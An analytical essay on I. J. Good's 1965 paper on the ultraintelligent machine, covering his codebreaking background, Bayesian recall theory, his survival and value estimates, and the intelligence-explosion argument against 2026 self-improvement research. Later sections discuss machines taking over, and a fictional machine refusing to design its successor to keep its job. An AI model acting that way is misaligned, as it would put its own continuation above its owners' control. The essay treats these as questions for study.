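# I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine beyond its famous passage

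## The paper, its author and what its pages contain

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by I. J. Good, is a 58-page paper on artificial intelligence, memory and the brain. It appeared in the mid-1960s in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*. Good (1916–2009), a British mathematician and statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He predicted that such a machine would design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". The paper is famous for that prediction, which takes up about one paragraph. Most of the other pages are about a theory of how the brain stores and recalls information. Good wanted such a theory because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, made of many simple units connected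 roughly as nerve cells are.

### Good's career up to the paper

Good took his doctorate in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 1941. He had no graduate training in statistics and became a statistician through war work. In May 1941 he reported to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and joined Hut 8, the section under Alan Turing that attacked the German navy's Enigma messages. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, traces Good's whole later outlook to his two years there. Turing began with the odds on a hypothesis and multiplied them by a factor for each new piece of evidence. This approach, which statisticians call Bayesian, was deeply out of favour at the time.

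A case from Good's next posting shows why he thought it mattered. In September 1943 he moved to the section under the mathematician Max Newman, which used the Colossus, an early electronic computer, against a German teleprinter cipher. The codebreakers there tried 1,271 possible settings of two cipher wheels and looked for one with an unusually high score. If a setting scored four standard deviations above average, the odds that it was right were about 3 to 1. Zabell reran the problem by simulation with typical values and got average odds of 2.97 to 1. In its early days, before Good brought Turing's methods over from Hut 8, the section had made the mistake of working out the odds only from how rarely a wrong setting scores so high. That happens about once in 30,000 tries, and dividing 30,000 by 1,271 gives odds of about 23 to 1. This calculation leaves out how probable that particular score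 would be if the setting were right.

Another wartime problem comes back in the paper itself. German operators picked three-letter groups from a book, and the codebreakers needed the probability of each of 17,576 possible groups from a sample too small to contain most of them. Turing's answer made use of how many groups had turned up once, how many twice, and so on. If a group has appeared r times in a sample of N, and n(r) is the number of different groups that have appeared exactly r times, then Turing's estimate of its probability is

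(r + 1)/N × n(r + 1)/n(r).

Good published the formula in 1953 with Turing's permission, but did not mention ciphers. Ten years later, in his draft on ultraintelligent machines, he wrote that estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred is one of the main difficulties in any theory of recall.

Good's first readers could not have known this background, because he did not disclose his Bletchley work until April 1976. He had seen the use of prior probabilities work daily against real ciphers, but he was not free to mention it. In the paper he remarks that very few statisticians in 1950 accepted that a rational person must take prior probabilities into account, and that those who did were still a minority when he wrote.

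After the war Good lectured on mathematics and electronic computing at Manchester, then returned to secret work in 1948 at GCHQ, the successor to Bletchley Park. His explanations for the move are hard to reconcile. Much later he said that the Cold War was heating up and he thought he could do more good in government service. But according to MacTutor, the history of mathematics archive at St Andrews, he said in the early 1950s that as a pure mathematician he might have discovered something bad people could misuse, whereas his work at GCHQ was pointless but harmless.

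He left GCHQ in 1959. His curriculum vitae, Virginia Tech's *Good IJ Vitae* (2004), lists a few weeks of consulting for IBM in 1958/59, on information retrieval and on an evaluation of the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's trainable network of artificial neurons. The two longest sections of the paper are also about retrieval and neural networks. Good later said that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb had provoked him to write the paper.

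### When and where Good wrote it

The paper grew out of two talks. Good gave the first in October 1962, at a conference on biocommunications at the Neuropsychiatric Institute of the University of California, Los Angeles, and the second in January 1963, in the artificial intelligence sessions of the IEEE's Winter General Meetings. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. Library catalogues date the printed volume to 1965 or 1966, and most people cite 1965. The earlier dates are the relevant ones for any comparison with other research, because Good had essentially settled the argument by the spring of 1963.

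The byline lists Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at Chilton in Berkshire, where Good held a joint research fellowship from 1964 to 1967. But he wrote the first draft while he was a consultant to the Communications Research Division of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States, a position he held from 1962 to 1964, according to Virginia Tech's record. He also thanks "Mrs. Euthie Anthony of IDA" for the typing. The curriculum vitae gives only years, so the amended version of May 1964 could date from before or after his move.

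According to a staff announcement, IDA's *Wayne Raskind, Begins role as Director of CCR-P*, the institute founded the division in Princeton in 1959 to apply mathematics to research in cryptology. NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, describes the division as a think tank related to the agency. Its director from 1962 was Richard Leibler, whose name is attached to a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Good's work for him is mostly unknown. Good later said that much of it was unclassified, but the only piece he would discuss was a monograph, *The Estimation of Probabilities* (1965). This is almost certainly the "separate monograph" to which he refers readers of the paper for the problem of events that have never occurred, so the two works date from about the same time. It is unclear whether the institute was interested in ultraintelligent machines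 or only provided a typist.

### What the 58 pages contain

The section lengths below are based on the starting pages in the contents list. They are approximate because a section can end partway down a page.

| Section | First page | Pages | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 31 | 2 | Why designing the machine requires a theory of the brain |
| 2. Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value | 33 | 4 | Definition, intelligence explosion, cost, likely hardware |
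| 3. Communication as Regeneration | 37 | 3 | How a listener turns a noisy sound into a word |
| 4. Some Representations of "Meaning" | 40 | 3 | Candidate accounts of what a word or statement means |
| 5. Recall and Information Retrieval | 43 | 11 | Remembering as a search through a library |
| 6. Cell Assemblies and Subassemblies | 54 | 20 | Thoughts as large groups of neurons firing together |
| 7. An Assembly Theory of Meaning | 74 | 3 | How the brain might hold the meaning of a statement |
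| 8. The Economy of Meaning | 77 | 1 | Why storing meanings is cheaper than storing wordings |
| 9. Conclusions | 78 | 2 | Opinions and predictions |
| 10. Appendix | 80 | 3 | Mathematics of associations among several events |
| References | 83 | 6 | |

Sections 5 and 6 fill 31 pages, slightly over half the paper. Section 2, which contains the famous passage, fills four pages, or about 7 per cent. Those pages also include, among other things, a proposal to connect artificial neurons by miniature radio and a suggestion that chess programs should play from shuffled starting positions, so that they cannot win with memorised openings.

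The sections follow a single argument, though Good often wanders from it. He opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. If the machine is to be a neural network that learns somewhat as a child does, its designers need some idea of how a network can hold memories and meanings. Good treats recall as a kind of document retrieval, in which the clues in a person's mind correspond to the words a library user offers. The best way to retrieve a document is to work out which one is most probable given those words. So the brain, if it recalls things well, must be doing something close to calculating probabilities, and in section 6 Good tries to say which parts of the brain could represent which terms of the probability formula. He calls all this speculative and offers no blueprint for the machine.

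### Neurons, synapses and Hebb's rule

A neuron is a nerve cell that "fires", or sends out brief electrical pulses, when it receives enough stimulation. Most of that stimulation comes through synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. A synapse can excite or inhibit the receiving neuron, strongly or weakly. Good assumes, as most neuroscientists now do, that long-term memory is stored largely in the pattern of these strengths, and that learning consists of changing them.

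Hebb's 1949 book contains a proposal for how the change comes about. When one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection from the first to the second grows stronger. Suppose neuron B needs several pulses at about the same moment before it fires, and neuron A regularly supplies one of them. Each time B fires with A's help, A's synapse on B gains a little. Eventually B fires with less support from elsewhere. Modellers usually write the rule as

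change in strength = learning rate × activity of A × activity of B.

Across a large network, neurons that are often active together come to excite one another, until activity in part of the group can set off the rest. Hebb called such a group a cell assembly, and he took each assembly to correspond to one element of thought.

In this simple form the rule only ever strengthens synapses, and a brain in which every synapse has reached its maximum has no pattern left in it. Good saw this problem and revised the rule so that strengths could also fall. He gave each synapse a limited number of possible strengths. When a synapse contributes to the firing of a neuron, it has a small probability of moving up one step, and when it lies idle for some time, it has a small probability of moving down one. Good also used the downward steps to explain forgetting.

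### Bayes' theorem in logarithms

A small invented library can illustrate the few ideas needed for the probability half of the paper. Suppose the librarian has records of 1,000 requests that ended with a satisfied customer. In 10 of them, the customer wanted a certain book on bridges (event D). In 50, the customer offered the word "arch" (event W). Both events occurred in 8 requests.

Eight of the 50 "arch" requests ended with the bridge book, so the conditional probability of D given W, written P(D | W), is 0.16. Without the word, the probability of D was 10 in 1,000, or 0.01. D is therefore 16 times as probable given W. Good calls this multiplier the association factor and its logarithm the mutual information between D and W, or I(D : W), which is 4 bits in base 2.

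The calculation gives the same result from the other end. Among all requests, "arch" occurs with probability 0.05; among requests for the bridge book, it occurs with probability 0.8, which is again 16 times as much. This symmetry is the content of Bayes' theorem, which allows one to get from the probability of the word given the book to the probability of the book given the word. In Good's notation the theorem becomes a sum:

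log P(D | W) = log P(D) + I(D : W).

With the library's numbers, –6.64 + 4 = –2.64, which is the logarithm of 0.16.

Good admits that this is only Bayes' theorem rewritten, and that Bayes' theorem is itself only the product rule of probability rewritten. He prefers the logarithmic form because its separate terms might correspond to separate physical mechanisms. A neuron roughly adds up the stimulation it receives, so if connection strengths represented amounts of information, a network could carry out Bayesian reasoning by adding.

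Weight of evidence is a related measure that uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds on the bridge book are 10 to 990 before the word appears and 8 to 42 afterwards. The word therefore multiplies the odds by about 18.9, and the logarithm of that factor is the weight of evidence. Turing measured it in decibans, ten times the logarithm to base 10, which gives 12.8 here. It is the natural measure for a codebreaker deciding whether a setting is right or wrong, and Good had devoted a chapter of his 1950 book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* to it.

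The other term, "mutual information", can easily confuse a reader who knows information theory. Good uses it for a quantity that concerns one particular word and one particular book, which computational linguists now call pointwise mutual information. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, used averages, and the term now normally means an average over everything that could happen, including all the requests in which neither the word nor the book came up. Good points out the difference himself. In the example, the average is about 0.03 bits, while Good's quantity is 4 bits.

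Suppose a second word, "steel", multiplies the probability of the bridge book by 4. If the two words are statistically independent, both in general and among requests for that book, their contributions add. The total is 4 bits plus 2 bits, which is a factor of 64 and gives a final probability of 0.64. But suppose the second word is instead "vault", and customers use it in exactly the same 50 requests as "arch". "Vault" alone is also worth 4 bits, so adding the two contributions gives a factor of 256 and a "probability" of 2.56, which is impossible. The right answer is still 0.16, because "vault" adds no new information. Words in ordinary language often overlap like this, so a workable formula needs correction terms for pairs of clues, for triples, and so on. Good calls these corrections interactions, and he attributes much of the brain's skill at recall to its ability to handle them.

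## The claim that human survival depends on the machine

Good opens the paper with a one-sentence paragraph: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He offers no argument for this claim and turns at once to the brain. He returns to survival in section 2, but only for half a sentence in the middle of an estimate of what the machine would be worth.

### The missing premises

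Taken literally, the sentence means that humanity will not survive without the machine. Good needs several further claims to support this. Something must threaten humanity's existence, and people must be unable to deal with the threat themselves, even with ordinary computers. The machine must be able to deal with it and stay docile enough for people to control. The danger must also be close, or there would be no need to build the machine early.

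The paper has very little on what threatens human survival. Good comes closest to naming a threat when he remarks that the machines will create social problems but might also solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". "Microbes" presumably means disease, and "men" could mean almost anything people do to each other. Good doesn't say which of these problems could end the species.

Good doesn't explain why human intellect falls short either, and one passage gives a reason to doubt that it does. Until the machine exists, he expects the best intellectual work to come from people and computers in very close partnership, with the computer supplying speed and accuracy and the person imagination. He expects the feats of such partnerships by about 1980 to encourage large grants for further work. If the partnerships are that impressive, they might also cope with the microbes and men.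 Good could have replied that the worst problems call for more imagination than any human partner has, but he doesn't.

The claim that the machine must be built "early" requires separate support. Suppose, for illustration, that without the machine humanity runs a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year. A delay of twenty years then carries an 18 per cent risk of extinction before the machine is built, which is a strong reason to hurry. If the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, the risk over the same delay is only 0.2 per cent, and it would probably be worth spending the twenty years on learning how to control the machine.

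Even the lower risk gives the opening sentence some truth. If that risk stays constant, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and about 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting 100,000. Good writes in section 2 that the machine will give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", and over an indefinite period almost any constant risk is fatal. A version of his claim could therefore be defended without any emergency, but then it would hardly matter whether the machine came in 1980 or 2080. To justify the word "early", Good needs a fatal danger that is also near.

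### A price in keyneses

Good raises the question of value because he expects the machine to be very expensive. He starts from an estimate by a writer named Carter that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good reasons that an ultraintelligent machine is "by definition" worth far more, and that since it offers humanity a good chance of survival, "it might not be extravagant" to value it at a megakeynes, or a million Keyneses. The unit is a joke, but Good uses it to work out how small a chance of success would justify the expense.

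Carter's figure for Keynes is £10¹¹, so a megakeynes is £10¹⁷. The world had about 3.3 billion people in 1965, so Keynes was worth about £30 per person by this estimate, and the machine would be worth about £30 million per person.

"By definition" is too strong here. Good's definition covers the machine's intellectual ability, but an economist's work has value to the world only if people act on it. A machine whose advice everyone ignored would still be ultraintelligent. Good had noticed this difficulty in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he remarked that the machines' suggestions would have to be sensible and also come in "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

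Good supposes that a hundred billion dollars might pay for simulating all the neurons of a brain, and of a whole man, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubts that anyone would put up more than about a millikeynes, a thousandth of a Keynes, and adds that even this might be hard to raise "without first building the machine!" A millikeynes is £100 million, or $280 million at the exchange rate of the time. At ten dollars each, that buys 28 million artificial neurons, about 0.3 per cent of the ten billion that a hundred billion dollars would buy. In the 1962 essay he had allowed that neuron counts might exaggerate the cost, because electronic parts would run about a million times as fast as neurons.

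How likely would success have to be for a millikeynes to be well spent? The break-even probability p satisfies

p × £10¹⁷ = £10⁸,

which gives p = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

Good gives a figure of his own, but the online transcription of the paper is corrupt at this point. It has "108", followed by a note to check the superscript. Neither 108 nor 10⁸ can be a probability, so it is fairly safe to infer that a minus sign was lost and the figure was 10⁻⁸. If so, Good asked for ten times the break-even chance, either as a margin or because he was rounding roughly.

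Neither number rules out much. Nobody in the 1960s could have distinguished a one-in-a-billion chance of success from one a hundred times smaller. With a megakeynes as the prize, almost any proposal that isn't impossible passes the test, even a very foolish one. The test should also count only the probability that the money adds. If somebody else would have built the machine anyway, a sponsor's £100 million buys only an earlier date, and the value of that depends on the yearly risk, which Good never discusses.

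### If the machine may do harm

The calculation so far treats the machine's value as positive, but Good writes in the same sentence as the megakeynes that "the sign is uncertain". In the next, he mentions "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant". In British usage, making workers redundant means laying them off, so he could be thinking of mass idleness. But he offers this as the opposite of surviving indefinitely, which suggests something worse. He had been blunter in a 1959 IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, where he wrote that the outcome could be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

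A negative sign is easy to add to the estimate. Let q be the probability that the machine, once somebody has built it, turns out well, and suppose that a bad outcome loses as much as a good one gains. The expected value of a finished machine is then

q × £10¹⁷ − (1 − q) × £10¹⁷ = (2q − 1) × £10¹⁷,

and the break-even chance of success becomes 10⁻⁹/(2q − 1). If q is 90 per cent, this is 1.25 × 10⁻⁹, hardly different from before. At 55 per cent it is 10⁻⁸. At 50 per cent no chance of success would justify spending a penny, and below 50 per cent a better chance of success makes the project worse. So the decision depends far more on q than on the odds of getting the machine to work, and Good gives no value for q. This is a strange omission from someone who, a few pages later, cites the "principle of rationality", the recommendation to maximise expected utility.

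The assumption of equal gains and losses is also doubtful, because the loss depends on what would have happened without the machine. If humanity is doomed without it, as the opening sentence implies, then a machine that destroys humanity takes away only the time that was left, and even a modest chance of a good outcome may be worth the risk. But if humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving on its own, a machine that offers "a good chance" of survival is worth building only if that chance is better than 90 per cent. The valuation therefore can't support the opening sentence, because it is clearly positive only for a reader who already believes that people are unlikely to survive without the machine.

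Good also asks whether a machine could feel pain, especially one with chemical artificial neurons, and whether its owners should dismantle it when it becomes obsolete. His estimate leaves out these ethical questions.

### The Cold War reading

The paper mentions no war, weapon or rival state, but nuclear war is the obvious candidate for a danger both fatal and near. Good gave his first talk on the paper's subject in the month of the Cuban missile crisis.

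The best-known account that fills the gap is by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention* (2013), he writes that Good saw humanity facing complex problems such as the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, and thought that only the better thinking of superintelligent machines could save it. Barrat doesn't quote Good listing these problems. He argues from Good's biography. Good was a Jew whose father had escaped the pogroms in Poland, and he had worked with early computers against Nazi Germany. Barrat suggests that if a machine could save the world in the 1940s, perhaps a far more intelligent one could solve humanity's problems in the 1960s.

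Barrat acknowledges that this is a "link in my mind". Golde Holtzman, a fellow statistician and old friend of Good's, told Barrat that three things stirred Good's feelings: the Second World War, the Holocaust and Turing's fate. The Cold War wasn't among them, and Good said that neural networks prompted the paper.

Some of Barrat's chronology doesn't fit. He names the missile crisis and President Kennedy's assassination among the events that led up to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but Good had already described an "explosion" in the 1959 lecture, and Kennedy died seven months after Good finished the first draft. The missile crisis could still have prompted the paper's opening sentence, which has no counterpart in the 1962 essay.

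The wartime analogy also supports Good's claim less than it might seem to. At Bletchley Park, people devised the methods and machines carried out the routine work at great speed. Good expected this kind of partnership to do the best work until the ultraintelligent machine arrived. If anything, its success against a mortal threat is a reason to doubt that survival requires an ultraintelligent machine.

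The 1962 essay is better evidence for a Cold War motive because it names the rival states, though Barrat quotes it only on overpopulation and unemployment. Good thought there should eventually be a single machine under United Nations control, since several machines might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into one. He called this "a possible route to world government". He was at least half joking (the next sentence is "Oracles of the world unite!"), but he was imagining machines that could settle a rivalry their owners could not. Good (1970) returned to the subject when he mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation.

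In 1962 Good expected the machines to bring rapid progress in medicine and information retrieval, but he didn't write that human survival depended on them. The problems he listed were ones the machines themselves would cause: overpopulation after the elimination of disease, and unemployment due to efficient robots. He was probably thinking of nuclear war when he wrote the 1965 paper's opening sentence. His defence work at the time is consistent with that, but it is still a guess because he didn't explain the sentence.

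### The 1998 note

Good himself eventually connected the sentence with the Cold War, while taking it back. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. He quoted the opening sentence, said these were his words "during the Cold War", and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that, because of international competition, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over". He also thought people were lemmings, which are popularly believed to follow one another over cliffs.

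The reference to the Cold War places the sentence in its period and suggests a motive, but it doesn't identify the threat. The amended sentence is also odd if read as literally as the original, because it would mean that humanity can die out only if somebody builds the machine. Good presumably meant that building it would probably lead to extinction.

In the 1962 essay, the American and Russian machines make peace on their owners' behalf. By 1998 Good thought that international rivalry would keep people from stopping the machines. In the estimate above, competition makes it more likely that somebody builds the machine. It may also lower q, because builders in a race have less time to make sure they can control the result, although Good doesn't spell this out.

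The note became public almost by accident. Nobody read the biography aloud at the award ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, who became Good's assistant in 1980 and remained a close friend, had a copy and gave it to Barrat after Good's death in 2009. Barrat thinks she was probably the only person who knew the biography existed. He is sometimes careless with details (he places Good in "Hut 18" at Bletchley Park, when it was Hut 8), but he quotes the passage directly, and there is no particular reason to doubt it.

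In *The human era is ending*, the philosopher John Gray (2023) repeats the passage while discussing Barrat's book. He attributes Good's change of mind to the prospect that machines would amend their own programming and escape the rules meant to keep them friendly. Good may well have worried about that, but the only reason he gives in the quoted passage is competition.

Barrat, who had previously grouped Good with optimists such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, calls the note a "U-turn". This exaggerates the change. Good had named both extermination and Utopia as possible outcomes in 1959, left open in the 1965 paper whether the machine's effect would be good or bad, and suggested in 1970 starting an association to deal with the machines' dangers. By 1998 he had considered both outcomes possible for almost forty years, and he now suspected that the worse one was more likely. A 2005 Virginia Tech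 technical report reprints the original sentence with the word "survival" unchanged, but a reprint is no evidence that he had changed his mind again.

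## The intelligence explosion passage, premise by premise

Good argues for the intelligence explosion in the first paragraph of section 2, before he gets to Keynes and the price. The argument takes three sentences, and he adds two more to complain that few people outside science fiction make the point. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human.
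2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, if it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The passage describes only what would happen if someone built an ultraintelligent machine. Elsewhere in the paper, Good predicts that someone will probably build one before 2000.

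### What follows from the definition alone

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine can't be refuted, but it already implies most of his conclusions. The machine is by definition far more intelligent than any human, so it surpasses human intelligence before it has designed anything. The claim about the last invention also follows from the definition. If a machine can invent better than everyone, people no longer need to invent, even if the machine never builds a successor. The explosion adds only that the gap keeps growing quickly.

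Good claims only what would happen if an ultraintelligent machine existed, so his definition doesn't quite assume what he should prove. But a sceptic will mostly want to dispute whether such a machine could exist, and the definition doesn't help settle that.

The argument can start from a less powerful machine, as it did in Good's 1959 IBM lecture. There he began with a machine that is merely "good enough", costing, say, $100 million, and put it to work designing a better one. The 1959 version is safer because its first machine only has to be good at designing machines and needn't surpass anyone at poetry or politics.

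The difference between the two versions matters in current research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model what happens when AI systems help improve AI. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with that research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into further improvement, so machines could get rapidly better at designing machines while improving much more slowly at everything else. Good's definition rules this out for the first ultraintelligent machine, but he doesn't say what its "better" successors would be better at.

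### From a better designer to a better machine

"Even better machines" could mean machines better than any that a person could design, and Good's definition does imply that an ultraintelligent machine could design those. But the explosion requires machines better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, which the definition doesn't guarantee it could design. Good compares the machine only with individual people, however clever. If ten thousand engineers, with computers to help them, spent ten years designing the first one, it might outdo each of them separately and still be a worse designer than all of them together.

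The obvious reply is to build more copies of the machine. In his 1962 essay, Good expected machines to communicate so closely that they could act as a single machine, an advantage over human committees, which rely on slow speech. This works if copies are cheap, but Good expected the first machine to be enormously expensive, so it might have been some time before anyone could afford ten thousand of them.

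It is also doubtful whether designing machines is purely intellectual, since somebody has to build and test the designs. An editorial note printed with the 1962 essay raised a version of this worry, suggesting that some problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time, and that human scientists might get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. Much of the testing in AI research today means running experiments on scarce computer chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Waiting for the same chips as everyone else will slow down even a machine that is a brilliant designer. Such a machine might choose its experiments better, and its earnings might buy more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the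 larger economic feedback loops to be slower.

There might also be a limit to how intelligent any machine can be. In 1962, Good suggested that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organise and end up "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can be too large. This would explain why people aren't much cleverer than they are. He preferred more mundane explanations, such as that a larger head would make people top-heavy, and these wouldn't apply to machines. He thought it "odds on" that machines faced no ceiling below the level of gifted humans. If there was such a ceiling, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it. But a ceiling slightly above human level would also prevent an explosion, and Good didn't estimate how likely that was.

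### Diminishing returns

Even if every machine designs a better one, an explosion doesn't follow, because the improvements might shrink. If each generation is 20 per cent better than the last, the twentieth successor is about 38 times as good as the original. But if the gains are 20 per cent, then 10, then 5, and keep halving, no machine will ever be more than about 46 per cent better than the original.

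The philosopher David Thorstad makes diminishing returns one of his main objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later improvements take more work. His example is computer chips, where doubling the density of components took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s. If machine intelligence is similar, each generation of machines faces a harder problem than the one before.

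The best reply is that better chips didn't make the chip industry's researchers much cleverer. In Good's explosion, the machines being built also do the research, so the question is whether their research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms and C the capability of AI systems. With human effort and computing power fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

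(effect of A on the pace of improvement) + (effect of C on the pace) × (effect of A on C) > 1,

where each effect is an elasticity. The first term describes what happens without help from AI. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, which supports Thorstad. If it were 0.4, for example, the loop through AI capability would have to contribute more than 0.6. When the total is below 1, the growth rate falls and the process fizzles out. At exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's sentence as an example of the mistake of treating automated research as sufficient for an explosion.

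*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar condition using a "reproduction number", a term from epidemiology. Small improvements compound across generations of AI systems if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below. In this model, the number doesn't have to pass 1 at any particular level of capability. If that is right, Good was wrong to tie the explosion to the ultraintelligent machine, since it could begin well before anyone had such a machine or fail to begin afterwards.

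Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean that capabilities become infinite in a finite time. But in a note to the 1962 essay, Good says that by "explosive" he means "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", and a burst of progress that later faded could meet that description. Diminishing returns therefore don't refute him outright, though his "unquestionably" is still much too strong.

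### Chalmers's version of the argument

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument to make more of its assumptions explicit. In his version, human-level AI leads to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and then to AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He claims each step only "absent defeaters", meaning that war, deliberate restraint or some other obstacle could prevent it.

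Chalmers argues from human-level AI to AI+ by assuming that people will create AI by an extendible method, one they can improve to produce greater intelligence. To argue from AI+ to AI++, he assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls a proportionality thesis.

Chalmers's version improves on Good's because it doesn't start with a machine that already surpasses every human. But it depends mostly on the proportionality thesis, which is roughly what Thorstad denies. Chalmers also treats diminishing returns as a serious obstacle. Neither philosopher can determine by reflection how fast research gets harder.

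### How far machines were improving machines in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough attempt to measure this. They score capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, and rearrange their condition into three factors:

(return to research) × (rise in research productivity per index point) × 6.5 > 1.

The 6.5 means that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. They set the return to research at 1, because they take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to triple each year. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising. At 9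 per cent, the product of the three numbers is about 0.6, below the 1 required.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent is enough. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort were growing fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 23 per cent.

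The evidence on productivity is also weak, because much of it is self-reported. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of roughly 4 times. Favaro and Clark reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. On tests of AI research, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but usually failed at complex debugging.

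Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report a common view among researchers that autonomous AI systems contribute to frontier research but make only the easy improvements. If so, the present speed-up may not last once those are gone. In a METR research note (2026), two of the economists behind the 15 per cent threshold call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

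None of these systems comes close to Good's definition, so the figures bear on the 1959 version of his argument. They show that machines can help design better machines, but they don't yet show an explosion.

### Bowden's cheaper brains

After the famous paragraph, Good answers B. V. Bowden, who had edited an early British book on computers. Bowden said on television in August 1962 that building a machine with the intelligence of a man was pointless, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agrees that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thinks it "fairly probable" that if somebody could build one, a machine at double the cost would be ultraintelligent.

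Good doesn't explain in the paper why the cost would only double, but he gave his reasoning in the 1962 essay. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors were human for only about the last million. Good inferred that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, and "a further small percentage increase" would produce a baby Newton or better. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By 1965 Good had raised the small percentage to a doubling, presumably because an ultraintelligent machine would have to far surpass Newton as well.

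The time evolution took is a poor guide to an engineer's costs. Later in the paper, Good reports an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, and jokes that some whales may be ultraintelligent. It is a joke because extra neurons alone aren't enough. The arrangement of the parts must matter a great deal, and an engineer doesn't learn how to arrange them by doubling the budget. Modern AI does improve fairly predictably with size. By the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, each doubling of training computation adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. But one doubling would take a machine from ordinary ability to ultraintelligence only if the gap between them were narrow, and Good had no way of knowing how wide it was.

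Chalmers's idea of an extendible method gives a better answer to Bowden. Having children is cheap, but it isn't obviously extendible, since spending twice as much doesn't produce a child who is twice as intelligent. Engineers can change a machine's parts and try again, and for that reason alone a machine of ordinary intelligence could be worth building, even at a loss. Good also conceded too much when he called such a machine uneconomical, because an ordinary mind running at anything like the speed he expected of electronic parts would be extremely useful.

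### The machine that won't design its successor

Good also mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thinks this difficulty can be overcome, since the machine could acquire new equipment and "gradually improve itself out of all recognition". In the 1962 essay he had suggested letting a selfish machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

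Self-improvement keeps the explosion going, but it may not satisfy the machine. If the machine is afraid of being replaced, it might be just as unhappy about changing beyond recognition. A machine that cares more about its goals than about keeping its job has a similar reason to hesitate, because a much-altered version of itself might not share those goals. It could still accept improvements that it was sure would leave its goals alone.

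Good treats the machine's refusal in the story as an obstacle to progress, and his solution is to let it have more equipment. The refusal should also have worried him as a failure of control, because the machine puts its own interests ahead of its owners' instructions.

### "Docile enough to tell us"

Good doesn't define "docile". His condition is weaker than his 1959 recommendation to give machines the aim of serving human beings, because the machine only has to answer a question. But it must know how people can control it and describe the method truthfully. People must then understand the answer well enough to use it, and the machine mustn't stop them. Ultraintelligence would help the machine find a method, though perhaps none exists and the truthful answer is that people can't control it.

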